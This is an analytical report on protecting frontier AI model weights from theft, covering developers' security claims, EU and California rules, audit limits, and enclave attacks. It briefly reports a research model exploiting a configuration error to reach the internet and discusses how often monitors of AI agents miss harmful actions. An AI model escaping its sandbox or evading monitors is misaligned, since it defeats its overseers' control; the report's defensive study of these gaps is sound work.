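The November measures would still supply some useful evidence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI trains models without live internet access, has teams of models try to escape, and automatically pauses the work if one gets online. These barriers could stop a model from sending out its own weights. However, the isolated environment where a model runs its code is usually separate from the machines that hold its weights, so a thief with a stolen administrator account might never encounter the barriers these models test. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company's monitors caught this, which is good evidence about detection, but the error shows that a barrier can fail for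 an ordinary reason.

### Google DeepMind and others

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) links RAND's security levels to capability thresholds. It recommends security generally in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with high-impact cyberattacks, or with harmful manipulation of people's beliefs. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI.

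SL2 is a low level for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since it isn't meant to stop a criminal syndicate. For a similar threshold, Anthropic claims protection against most cybercriminal groups. Google's ranking makes sense if the greatest danger from theft is that the thief gains the means to build further models, but it is hard to reconcile with Larkfield's calculation, in which one leak to the public could multiply the expected harm by a hundred. The levels are also recommendations for how secure a model should be, so Google would have to show separately that its models meet them.

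In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft promises to protect models with high-risk capabilities against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. For critical-risk models, it acknowledged that security practices still needed work and suggested measures such as tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth. xAI went further in August 2025, stating that its standards were already sufficient to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. This claim is clearer than OpenAI's and stronger than Anthropic's, which is qualified by "most", so xAI has more to prove. Meta's framework, also from February 2025, commits the company to limiting access to its riskiest models and protecting them against hacking, but doesn't name an attacker.

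| Developer | Attackers in scope | Attackers excluded | Level named | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers; unsophisticated insiders | State programs that target it; about ten non-state groups with state-scale resources; insiders with access to weight systems | ASL-3, its own standard; recommends about SL4 for some future models | Ten controls; broad alignment with outside standards |
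| OpenAI | Insiders; no class of outsider named | None named | None | List of measures; audits, certification and red teaming, without results |
| Google DeepMind | Those implied by RAND's levels | Those above the recommended level | SL2 to SL4, as recommendations | The framework sets targets |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | None named | None | List of planned safeguards |
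| xAI | Motivated non-state actors | States, by implication | None | Its own statement that its standards suffice |
| Meta | No class named | None named | None | Commitment to limit access and prevent theft |

The developers that list no exclusions do not have the strongest claims. An auditor could begin to test Anthropic's claim, which has a long list of exclusions, but not Meta's, even though the exclusions make Anthropic's claim look weaker.

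### What European law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. A company with poor security would be in breach even if it described that security honestly. The Act does not define "adequate". Its introductory recitals mention model theft and accidental leaks, and suggest securing the weights, but do not specify which attackers providers must defend against or what level of security they must reach.

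A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in some of the detail. The code is voluntary. Providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show the European Commission in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

Under the code's security commitment, a developer sets a "security goal" that specifies the attackers its measures should stop. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any others the developer expects, and it must account for the model's capabilities. A March 2025 draft set the minimum at SL3 or its equivalent, but the final version has no minimum, so a developer has much more freedom to choose a goal it already meets.

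Anthropic's claim shows how much this freedom matters. The code says the goal must include insider threats, and Anthropic includes some insiders but leaves out everyone who can get access to the systems holding the weights. Whether that is enough depends on how the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, interprets "insider threats". Anthropic's public scope would be too narrow under a strict interpretation, while a lenient one would let a developer meet the requirement by covering only the insiders least able to steal the weights.

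An appendix to the code lists security measures and the objective behind each group of them. The measures include a register of every device and location that stores the weights, which is the evidence Larkfield needed for its sub-claim about copies. They also include encryption, restricted interfaces, background checks, isolation to keep models from copying themselves out, and, for assurance, security reviews and red teaming. OpenAI's framework follows this appendix closely, with matching headings for protecting unreleased weights, hardening interfaces, insider threats and assurance. The code also requires developers to name the attackers, but that requirement comes before the appendix, and OpenAI's public framework does not address it.

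A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It must also give the AI Office a report on each model that describes its security goal and measures and explains how the measures meet the goal. Developers' public claims lack this explanation. The code comes close to requiring a security argument, though it doesn't require an estimate of the probability of theft, and the AI Office sees far more of the argument than the public does. How much a developer has to prove will depend on how strictly the Commission uses its enforcement powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

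The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than a set amount of computation, to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. "Unreleased" most naturally describes the weights rather than the product, so the requirement should cover a model that customers can use online but cannot download.

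The law sets no minimum for those practices. Suppose Larkfield wrote that it encrypts its weights and lets 300 people copy them. It would meet this part of the law if the description was accurate and it kept to the practice, even though the practice would fall short of SL3. SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they use outside parties to assess their safeguards, but that description can be truthful even if the outside parties never test the protection of the weights.

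SB 53 still prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives outsiders a reason to believe a specific statement, such as "two people approve every copy". It also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to avoid such statements, because a vague one like "access is tightly managed" is much harder to prove false. The prohibition is therefore most useful when claims are already specific, and SB 53 does little to require that specificity.

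The two systems also differ after a theft. If someone steals Larkfield's weights and nobody gets hurt, under the European code Larkfield should send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of the theft. SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A stolen model might not cause an injury for months, or might cause one that nobody traces back to it, so the absence of recorded incidents in California would be poor evidence that developers had kept their weights secure.

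## Which controls can be audited today, and what does a passed audit show?

Anthropic and OpenAI both cite SOC 2 and ISO 27001 when describing how they protect their weights. These are general information security standards, and thousands of companies that have never trained a model hold the same reports and certificates. Each audit produces an attestation, a signed statement that certain controls exist and have operated as described. How far that statement would support Larkfield's claim depends mostly on which systems the auditor examined and how much the company promised its controls would do.

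### What the auditor does and signs

SOC 2 is a reporting scheme of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system, lists its controls, and signs an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls meet the scheme's criteria. An independent accounting firm then runs tests and signs an opinion. The company chooses which system the report describes. It must include the security criteria and can choose to add those for availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy.

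A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often a year. Suppose Larkfield requires two people to approve any access to the weights. A Type 1 auditor would read the rule and check the settings of the approval software on, say, 1 March. A Type 2 auditor would also pick some names from the list of everyone who got access during the year and ask to see the second approval for each. The full Type 2 report includes the auditor's tests and any exceptions found. An auditor can give a clean opinion despite minor exceptions, so reading the full report is far more informative than knowing only that the company passed.

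ISO 27001 is an international standard for a management system, the routine an organisation uses to identify risks to its information, choose controls and check that they work. The company sets the scope, assesses its own risks, and writes a statement covering the standard's 93 reference controls and justifying any it leaves out. An outside certification body reviews the documents, checks that staff follow them, and issues a certificate. The certificate concerns the routine more than its results, so a company that recognises that a foreign state could steal its weights, and formally accepts that risk, can conform to the standard just as well as one that spends heavily to prevent the theft.

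The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the third standard, SP 800-53, but issues no certificate for it. The standard, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, is a catalogue of controls for everything from mobile phones to weapons systems. Organisations choose controls from it and fill in blanks in many of them. For example, the dual authorisation control, reprinted in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, requires two people to approve whichever commands or actions the organisation specifies. One company could specify copying model weights and another changing payroll records, and both would have implemented the control.

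The organisation also chooses how thorough the assessment is. Assessors can examine documents and equipment, interview staff, or test the controls directly. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, written for an earlier revision of the catalogue, describes three degrees of rigour for each method. At the basic degree, an assessor reads a policy for required content and obvious errors, and checks a representative sample of the items being assessed. At the highest degree, the assessor analyses the material thoroughly and takes a larger sample. The organisation decides which methods are worth the cost. Under the current assessment guide, by Pillitteri of NIST, organisations can also adapt the procedures to their own tolerance for risk. "Assessed against SP 800-53" can therefore mean anything from a quick reading of policies to weeks of testing.

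### Which systems the auditor examined

OpenAI publishes enough about its audits to show what a typical scope looks like. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, its latest Type 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and includes every category of criteria except processing integrity. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the products that its various audits cover. Eight, including the API and the coding assistant Codex, are for businesses and other organisations, and two are for government. The list includes no training cluster, research system or store of unreleased weights.

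The audit may still be relevant to some copies of the weights. The API needs a server with the weights loaded to answer customers, so the auditors may well have examined systems that hold them. Company-wide controls, such as the rules for staff logins, may also protect research machines. But a list of products establishes neither point. If Larkfield commissioned a report with the same scope, it would at best support the top claim for the cloud provider's two data centres, and no audit would cover the training cluster or research servers.

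The scope of Anthropic's audits is harder to determine. In its May 2025 report on the introduction of ASL-3, Anthropic listed a SOC 2 Type 2 attestation and certificates for ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. An Anthropic help page about its commercial products lists the same three. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, a sales document from a government technology supplier, places the API in a "production environment" (the systems that serve customers) that SOC 2 auditors have assessed. Neither description of the scope mentions the clusters where Anthropic trains its models or runs its experiments.

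According to the May 2025 report, outside auditors also reviewed Anthropic's initial design for the ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions" for improving it. This review is more relevant than any of the certificates because the auditors looked at the protection of weights in particular, and a review that leads to changes is probably serious. But it covered an early design, so it is closer to a Type 1 report than a Type 2, and Anthropic published neither the suggestions nor its response to them.

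### What a sample can miss

Auditors rarely check every record. Suppose Larkfield grants access to its weights 1,000 times in a year, and 20 of those grants lacked the second approval. An auditor who picks 25 grants at random has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. If only one grant lacked the approval, the chance falls to 2.5 percent.

Checking only a sample of grants is tolerable when the auditor wants to know whether people generally follow a rule, as in most business audits. It is much less tolerable here, because a thief may need only one improper grant. Larkfield could ask the auditor to check all 1,000 grants with a short program instead of picking 25. This would take little extra work, because approval software records its decisions in a form that a computer can read.

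Even a complete check covers only logged events, and a fault at Anthropic shows how misleading a log can be. From May 2025 until April 2026, a setting turned off the biological weapons filters on traffic from about 50,000 outside contractors who rate its models' answers. As ai.rud.is points out, the same setting turned off the logging of anything the filters would have flagged. An auditor who sampled flagged exchanges from this traffic to check how staff had handled them would have found no mistakes, because there were no records to sample. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

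A log of access to weights could fail in the same way as those filters, though the filters had nothing to do with weight theft. Larkfield's auditor should therefore test the log as well as read it. For example, an authorised employee could open the weights at an agreed time, and the auditor could check that the access appears in the log.

### The ten controls in Anthropic's risk report

The ten controls Anthropic listed in February 2026 are a useful test of how far auditing can go, because they are specific and the company says it uses them. The table lists the records an auditor could ask for and how much a pass would show.

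| Control | Record an auditor can inspect | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party approval | Log of requests, with the reason, second approver and expiry time | Every logged grant had a second approver | Access outside the approval system; careless approval; collusion | Developer |
| Binary allowlisting, so that only approved software runs on staff devices | Device settings, list of approved programs, record of blocked ones | Unapproved programs do not run on the devices checked | Flaws in approved software; servers | Developer |
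| Hardware security keys for logging in | Login settings and sign-in records | A stolen password is not enough to log in | An attacker who controls a device that is already logged in | Developer |
| Device authorisation | Register of company devices, matched against sign-ins | Only registered devices signed in to systems with weights | A registered device under an attacker's control | Developer |
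| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | Session settings and sign-in times | A stolen session stops working within the hour | What an attacker can do in an hour | Mostly developer |
| Central monitoring | List of connected systems, sample of alerts, response times | Those systems send logs, and staff respond to alerts | Whether the software would recognise an unfamiliar theft | Mostly developer |
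| Egress limits | Network settings, traffic records, a trial transfer | The limit held on the routes tested | Other routes; whether the limit is low enough | Developer and cloud provider |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Storage policies and a refused trial copy | The system blocks copies to unapproved cloud storage | Exceptions to the policy; the provider's own staff | Developer and cloud provider |
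| Network segmentation | Firewall rules and connection tests | The systems tested cannot reach each other | Pairs that nobody tested; shared administrators | Developer and cloud provider |
| Network source policies | Access rules and a refused trial request | Stolen credentials do not work from an unapproved location | An attacker inside an approved location | Developer and cloud provider |

Two-party approval is probably the easiest to audit well. Under the system Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Each step leaves a record with a name and a time, so an auditor could find every grant that lacked a second approver or stayed active past its expiry. The records would not show whether the second person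 read the reason before approving, but an auditor might get some idea from how long approvers take and how often they refuse. The risk that two employees conspire belongs in the part of the case about insiders.

Binary allowlisting is also easy to check, but a passed audit shows less. Anthropic claimed only that this control, together with software that monitors its devices for attacks, blocks less sophisticated malware. An auditor who finds that every laptop refuses unapproved programs has confirmed that claim. This is useful evidence of protection against OC1 and OC2 attackers, but much weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who can exploit a flaw in an approved program.

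A pass on egress limits could show almost nothing, because auditors compare a control with the company's own description of it. If the company had promised only that a limit exists, an auditor could properly pass one that lets the whole model out in an afternoon. In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected them to become low enough that a thief would find it very hard to take the weights before someone noticed. In February 2026, it wrote that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect, but it didn't say how fast they let data leave. Larkfield should include in its description the limit itself and the transfer-time calculation that justifies it.

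Exceptions affect all ten controls. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining work. This is normal, since almost every company lets a few old systems or urgent jobs skip a rule. But a control that works on 99 percent of machines is a poor defence if the weights are on the other 1 percent. Some of the caveats that Anthropic redacted in August may concern such exceptions. An auditor with the full list of exceptions could check whether each one applies to a system that holds weights, which might be more valuable than sampling more ordinary cases.

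### Controls that need a cloud provider's cooperation

An auditor can check most of the first six controls in the table from the developer's own settings and logs. Hourly re-authentication is borderline because the provider's software enforces it, but the developer can see the sign-in times.

The last four involve networks and storage that often belong to someone else. If Larkfield configures its cloud provider's software to refuse any transfer to an outside account, Larkfield's auditor can inspect the setting and try a transfer. But the auditor can establish whether the provider's administrators can override the setting, or did so last year, only from the provider's records.

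This matters for a large share of the copies that developers keep. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as its own service. Anthropic requires outside partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including multifactor authentication, audit logs, protections against insiders, and approval before anyone gets access to a deployed model. This requirement is good evidence of what Anthropic asked for, but evidence that the partners comply has to come from the partners or from someone they give access to.

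A developer usually relies on its provider's SOC 2 report. The developer's own auditor may then use the carve-out method, which leaves the provider's controls out of the audit, and the developer's report is based on the assumption that those controls work. Larkfield would have to obtain the provider's report and check that it covers the same services and dates. It would also have to check whether the provider's auditor tested what the provider's staff can do on machines that hold customers' weights. If that auditor carved out another supplier, such as the company that maintains the machines, Larkfield would have to obtain and check that supplier's report too.

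Automated testing can fill part of this gap. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic described tests that run when its engineers change infrastructure code. If two machines are not supposed to exchange traffic, a test checks that they can't. This is better evidence of segmentation than a copy of the firewall rules, because it shows how the network behaves, regardless of who owns the equipment. An auditor could ask for a year of results, but the results would cover only the connections that someone had thought to forbid. Anthropic also runs such tests "where appropriate" rather than everywhere.

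### Properties with no accepted test

Some of what a security case needs to establish has no audit procedure, most obviously resistance to zero-days. An auditor can measure how quickly Larkfield installs software updates, but an update exists only for a flaw that the software's maker knows about. If a company installs every update within a day, its update records will look the same whether its software has dozens of unknown flaws or none.

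An audit also provides little evidence that employees would resist recruitment. Suppose a criminal group befriends one of Larkfield's engineers, learns about her debts, and waits two years before making an offer. An auditor can confirm that Larkfield checked her background when it hired her and that she attended the training on suspicious approaches, but neither record is strong evidence that she will refuse. The auditor can't estimate the staff's resistance from past offers either, because employees who accepted one are unlikely to have reported it.

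Monitoring falls partly into this group. An auditor can easily confirm that the software is running and that staff respond to its alerts, but it is much harder to measure what share of real thefts it would catch. An auditor could estimate that share by staging attacks and counting how many the software flags. Anthropic has published such counts for a different system, which watches its own AI agents for harmful actions. In April 2026, two versions of that monitor flagged 90 and 87 percent of a set of hard test cases. When 200,000 tokens of harmless text came before and after each case, the figures fell to 5 and 32 percent. Anthropic noted that the second test is less like its real setup, in which the monitor runs many times on a long transcript.

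Coverage, the share of activity a monitor examines, also matters. According to ai.rud.is, by August one of Anthropic's monitors for AI agents examined only 0.2 percent of one class of internal traffic. A developer could truthfully say "we monitor internal traffic" whether its monitor examined 0.2 percent of that traffic or all of it, and whether it caught 5 percent of test cases or 90 percent. Anthropic's February appendix on weight security gives neither a detection rate nor a coverage figure for its monitoring of access to weights. Until a developer supplies both, passing an audit of this control shows little about whether the developer would notice a theft.

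### Why a certificate is not a security level

RAND defines each security level by the kind of attacker it should stop. General standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 don't specify an attacker because they also have to apply to hospitals and payroll companies. A SOC 2 auditor assesses whether a company's controls meet general criteria and its commitments to customers. Under ISO 27001, the company decides which risks are acceptable.

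NIST's low, moderate and high baselines rank the harm that a loss would cause, not the capability of the attacker. OpenAI's two government products are authorised at the moderate level of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, which uses these baselines. "Moderate" here means that a breach could do serious harm to a government agency. A very capable state may still try to break into a system that holds moderately sensitive data.

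Two companies with identical certificates can therefore be at very different RAND levels, as long as each has described its practices accurately and judged its risks acceptable. Certificates are most useful at the bottom of RAND's scale. Auditors routinely check most of the SL1 measures, so a recent Type 2 report whose scope included every system with weights would be good evidence for most of them. It would be weak evidence for the SL3 measures that are specific to weights, such as copy-resistant interfaces.

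One NIST publication, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), does name a kind of attacker, the advanced persistent threat. It sets out extra protections for sensitive government information that contractors hold and these attackers target. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, associates such threats mainly with states such as China and Russia. A developer could apply the same requirements to its weights. But Pillitteri and Ross do not expect any agency to select all of them, so a contractor might have to meet a handful or nearly the whole set. The attacker category is also broad, covering both OC4 and OC5 operations.

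*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to connect a standard to a RAND level, but it covers only SL5. It is a preliminary draft, published in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security staff from frontier developers. It uses RAND's OC5 definition as the threat and presents its requirements as an overlay on SP 800-53, which is a document that adapts the catalogue to a particular use. An overlay can specify details that the catalogue leaves open and that two companies might otherwise implement differently. For example, the draft requires dual authorisation for critical operations involving the most sensitive models, so a company that used dual authorisation only for payroll would not meet the requirement.

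Nobody can yet certify a developer against this draft. Thiergart and colleagues concentrated on requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and acknowledge that SL5 needs many other controls. They left the comparison with existing high-security baselines, including FedRAMP High, to later versions, so a developer that already meets one of those baselines can't use the draft to find out what it still lacks. For secure buildings, the draft adapts a US intelligence standard but lets the company's chief security officer or site manager accredit them. An outsider would be relying on the company's own approval for one of the most important parts of the claim.

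NIST is also preparing SP 800-53 overlays for AI, organised by how an organisation uses AI rather than by attacker. Organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, still lists specifying the technical controls, access policies and monitoring for SL3 to SL5 as a project for someone to take on. If Larkfield hired an auditor to check its SL3 claim today, the auditor would have to work from RAND's list and decide what counts as, say, an adequate insider threat programme, and another auditor could reasonably choose a different standard.

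## Can hardware prove that weights are used only in an approved environment?

Even a good audit gives Larkfield little evidence about what its cloud provider's servers run from day to day. Modern server chips can supply some of that evidence through hardware attestation, in which a chip issues a signed report of the software it has loaded. Larkfield can withhold the key that decrypts its weights until it has checked the report. Unlike an audit attestation, the report covers a single machine at one moment, and Larkfield can demand a new one each time a server requests the key.

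Encrypting the weights in storage does not protect them while the model is running, because the server has to decrypt them to run it. Methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by confining the decrypted weights to an isolated part of the machine, called a trusted execution environment or enclave.

### How an enclave gets the key

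Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for AI models. Pattern Labs is now called Irregular. Applied to Larkfield, the design works as follows:

1. Larkfield encrypts the finished weights and puts the file in the provider's ordinary storage. The decryption key stays on a key server.
2. One of the provider's machines starts an enclave. The hardware prevents all other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading the enclave's memory, and turns off the tools that programmers use to inspect a running program.
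3. As the enclave's software loads, the machine computes a hash of each part. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software at all. These hashes are called measurements.
4. The hardware puts the measurements into a report, along with a public key that the enclave has just generated. It signs the report with a private key rooted in the hardware.
5. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurements with Larkfield's list of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Only the enclave can unlock it.
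6. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and runs the model.

The design assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the enclave, including the network and the storage. A provider's administrator who copied the encrypted file would be unable to use it. This would support Larkfield's sub-claim about copies, since encrypted files matter much less than unencrypted ones. An auditor could also check the key server's log to see every time a machine received the key.

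How well this protects the weights depends largely on where the key server runs. The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient choice because it may already support these checks. But someone who took over Larkfield's administrator account could edit the rule for releasing the key and decrypt the weights without attacking an enclave. Larkfield could run the key server on its own machines, but it would then have to write the software that checks the reports, and a mistake in that software could let a false report through. The third option is to put the key server inside an enclave too, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. Larkfield is claiming only SL3, so it could choose any of the three, but the first would again let one administrator switch off several layers.

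### What a valid report establishes

A valid report supports only the claim that a genuine chip had loaded exactly this software when it signed the report. Larkfield needs other evidence for most of what it wants to conclude.

| Statement | Does a valid report establish it? | Other evidence Larkfield needs |
|---|---|---|
| The machine loaded the approved program | Yes, if the signing key is secret and the signature scheme is sound | None |
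| The program matches the source code that reviewers read | No | Independent builds that produce an identical program |
| The program has no flaw that an attacker could use | No | Code review and adversarial tests |
| The chip works as its maker describes | No | Outside research on the chip; trust in the maker |
| The machine is in an approved data centre | No | A register of approved chips and their locations |
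| Nobody is tampering with the machine | No | Evidence about physical security at the site |
| No unencrypted copy exists elsewhere | No | The register of copies and the scan |

The second row matters because reviewers read source code, but the chip measures the finished program built from it. An attacker who controls the build system could insert code that no reviewer sees. With a reproducible build, Larkfield and its provider can each build the program from the same source and check that the results are identical.

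Flaws in approved software are harder to rule out. The enclave may contain an operating system and large code libraries, and an attacker can exploit a bug in one of them after loading without changing the original measurements. Old versions also pose a risk if they remain approved. Suppose Larkfield discovers a serious flaw in version 3 of its program and installs version 4, but leaves version 3 on the approved list. An attacker who can start machines could run version 3, obtain a valid report, receive the key and then exploit the flaw. An auditor should therefore check what Larkfield has removed from the list as well as what is on it.

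Larkfield also has no practical way to inspect a chip's circuits, so it has to trust the maker. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists several cases in which such trust was misplaced. In February 2025, for instance, Google found that AMD processors used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. An attacker could use this weakness to load malicious microcode beneath AMD's enclave protections. In 2024, an attack called HyperTheft extracted model weights through a side channel, meaning indirect signs of what a protected program is doing.

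### What the hardware supports and who uses it

AI models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processors, so the protection has to extend beyond the main processor. Some accelerators can receive encrypted weights, decrypt them in their own memory, and produce their own attestation. Nvidia's H100 has had such a mode since 2023, and *AI Security Priorities* also lists AMD's MI300 and Amazon's Nitro and Trainium among the hardware that developers can work with now.

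A developer can instead attach an ordinary accelerator to an enclave on the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight", because the weights travel between the two chips unencrypted. Their design also treats the accelerator as a single device and does not cover the links between accelerators. Larkfield's 1-terabyte model would have to be spread over many accelerators, so Larkfield would need a separate argument that those links are secure.

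Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell confidential computing, and Google announced a version with H100s in May 2025. There is much less public evidence that frontier developers protect their main models this way. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announced the design, described the company as "researching and building" the technology, and gave weight security as one of two reasons for adopting it. None of the ten controls in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a form of hardware attestation.

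*AI Security Priorities* reported in July 2026 that Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing into production. It called the gap between demonstrations and production systems substantial. Developers have to manage keys for large numbers of machines, monitor systems they have deliberately made hard to observe, and investigate incidents without looking inside an enclave. Hardware makers also have no common format for attestation reports, so an auditor who can check one maker's reports may not be able to check another's. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services built on this technology by mid-2027. That is one person's forecast, but it suggests that a safety case written today could rarely rely on such a system.

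Even a complete deployment would cover only part of Larkfield's claim, because the design is only for inference. During training, the weights usually exist unencrypted before anyone puts them into the protected system. Larkfield could train inside enclaves too, or harden the training cluster and destroy the unencrypted copies afterwards. If it did neither, a thief could take the weights from the training cluster or a research server.

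### Physical attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks that defeat enclaves. WireTap and Battering RAM work on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel (2025) said the affected Intel products were its third-generation Xeon processors. TEE.fail followed within weeks and, according to The Hacker News (2025), was the first such attack demonstrated on DDR5, the memory in newer servers. It works on Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, so replacing older servers with these models would not have prevented physical attacks.

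TEE.fail requires physical access to the server. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says that the attacker must also control the machine's operating system and that the attack takes three minutes. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that control of the operating system is necessary only in some cases and that the equipment costs less than $1,000. Even RAND's weakest class of attacker, OC1, can afford that, so the cost stops almost nobody and the main obstacle is getting physical access to the machine.

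The researchers, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. Anyone with such a key can put a valid signature on a false report. The stolen keys also undermined Nvidia's protections, so AI workloads could run outside an enclave while appearing to run inside one. According to Particle News, the researchers reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

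Intel responded that TEE.fail did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope for its products. AMD took the same view, and SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue a fix. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5, an enclave must include protection against physical attacks. A developer therefore cannot support an SL4 claim with these processors alone.

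### What this means for a third party's data centre

Before these attacks, Larkfield might have argued that its provider's staff didn't need to be trustworthy, because even a dishonest technician could not read the enclave's memory. It now has to show that nobody with access to the machines has tampered with them. The evidence for this is locks, cameras, visitor logs and records of who serviced which server. Larkfield would have to get that evidence from the provider, and hardware attestation was attractive largely because it promised to make such evidence unnecessary. (Whether the provider's staff count as insiders is itself in dispute.)

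The attacker may not need to enter the provider's building. If Larkfield's key server accepts a report from any genuine chip of the right model, the attacker could extract a key from a server they own and use it to sign a report that the key server would accept. They would still need the encrypted weights and a way to reach the key server. Larkfield can remove most of this risk by registering the individual chips in its provider's two data centres and rejecting reports from any others. A reviewer should ask for this register, because without it the security of the weights depends on every chip of that model in the world.

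The attacks most weaken claims about on-premises deployment, which *AI Security Priorities* presents as one of the arrangements that confidential computing makes possible. The customer controls the building, the server and the operating system, so it has all the access that TEE.fail requires and as much time as it likes. If Larkfield sent its weights to such a customer, its case would have to rest mainly on the customer's honesty or on tamper-resistant equipment.

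Amazon's Nitro system is a partial exception to this, since the published attacks were on Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware. Amazon designed Nitro to prevent its own operators from getting access and includes that promise in its terms of service. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Amazon's claims in 2023, which is better evidence than a promise alone. But the review predates the attacks, and a lack of published attacks on Nitro doesn't show that it would resist one.

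### The December 2026 warnings about cryptography

TEE.fail steals a signing key from a machine. An attacker who could forge the signatures mathematically would not have to touch a machine. That possibility became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not publish their methods or identify the affected schemes. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer schemes designed to withstand quantum computers.

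People disagree about how alarming this is. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince, who had received a briefing, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main older families, could be at risk. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) quotes Keenan Skelly, who runs the security company Divergent Labs, as saying that "nobody broke RSA" and that only the timetable was new. Outsiders can't settle the question without the details. But Anthropic and OpenAI know the details, and they have brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is fairly strong evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously.

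Attestation relies on the kind of cryptography Prince described. According to Particle News, the Intel attestation keys that TEE.fail recovered belong to an elliptic-curve signature scheme. If an attacker could forge those signatures, a machine with no enclave could send the key server a report with the right measurements and a valid signature. A register of approved chips might not help, because the attacker could forge a report from a registered chip.

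Larkfield might not be able to fix this with a software update. The US National Security Agency warned that the cryptography in hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys that attestation depends on, may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime (NSA, 2026). Organisations may have to replace the hardware. Even if Larkfield moved its own systems to new cryptography by June 2027, its provider's servers might still sign reports with the old scheme. Because Larkfield's top claim covers the whole of 2027, Larkfield would need either the provider's replacement schedule as evidence or a way to protect the weights that doesn't depend on those signatures.

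Larkfield can more easily change how it encrypts the messages that carry the decryption key, but the change would protect only future messages. An attacker who has recorded an old exchange and stolen the encrypted weights can keep both until someone finds a way to break the encryption. NSA reports that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. A forged signature, by contrast, is useful only while a key server still accepts the old scheme. Larkfield should therefore replace the encryption for these messages first, then encrypt the weights again under a new key and delete the old files, although this would not protect any copy already stolen.

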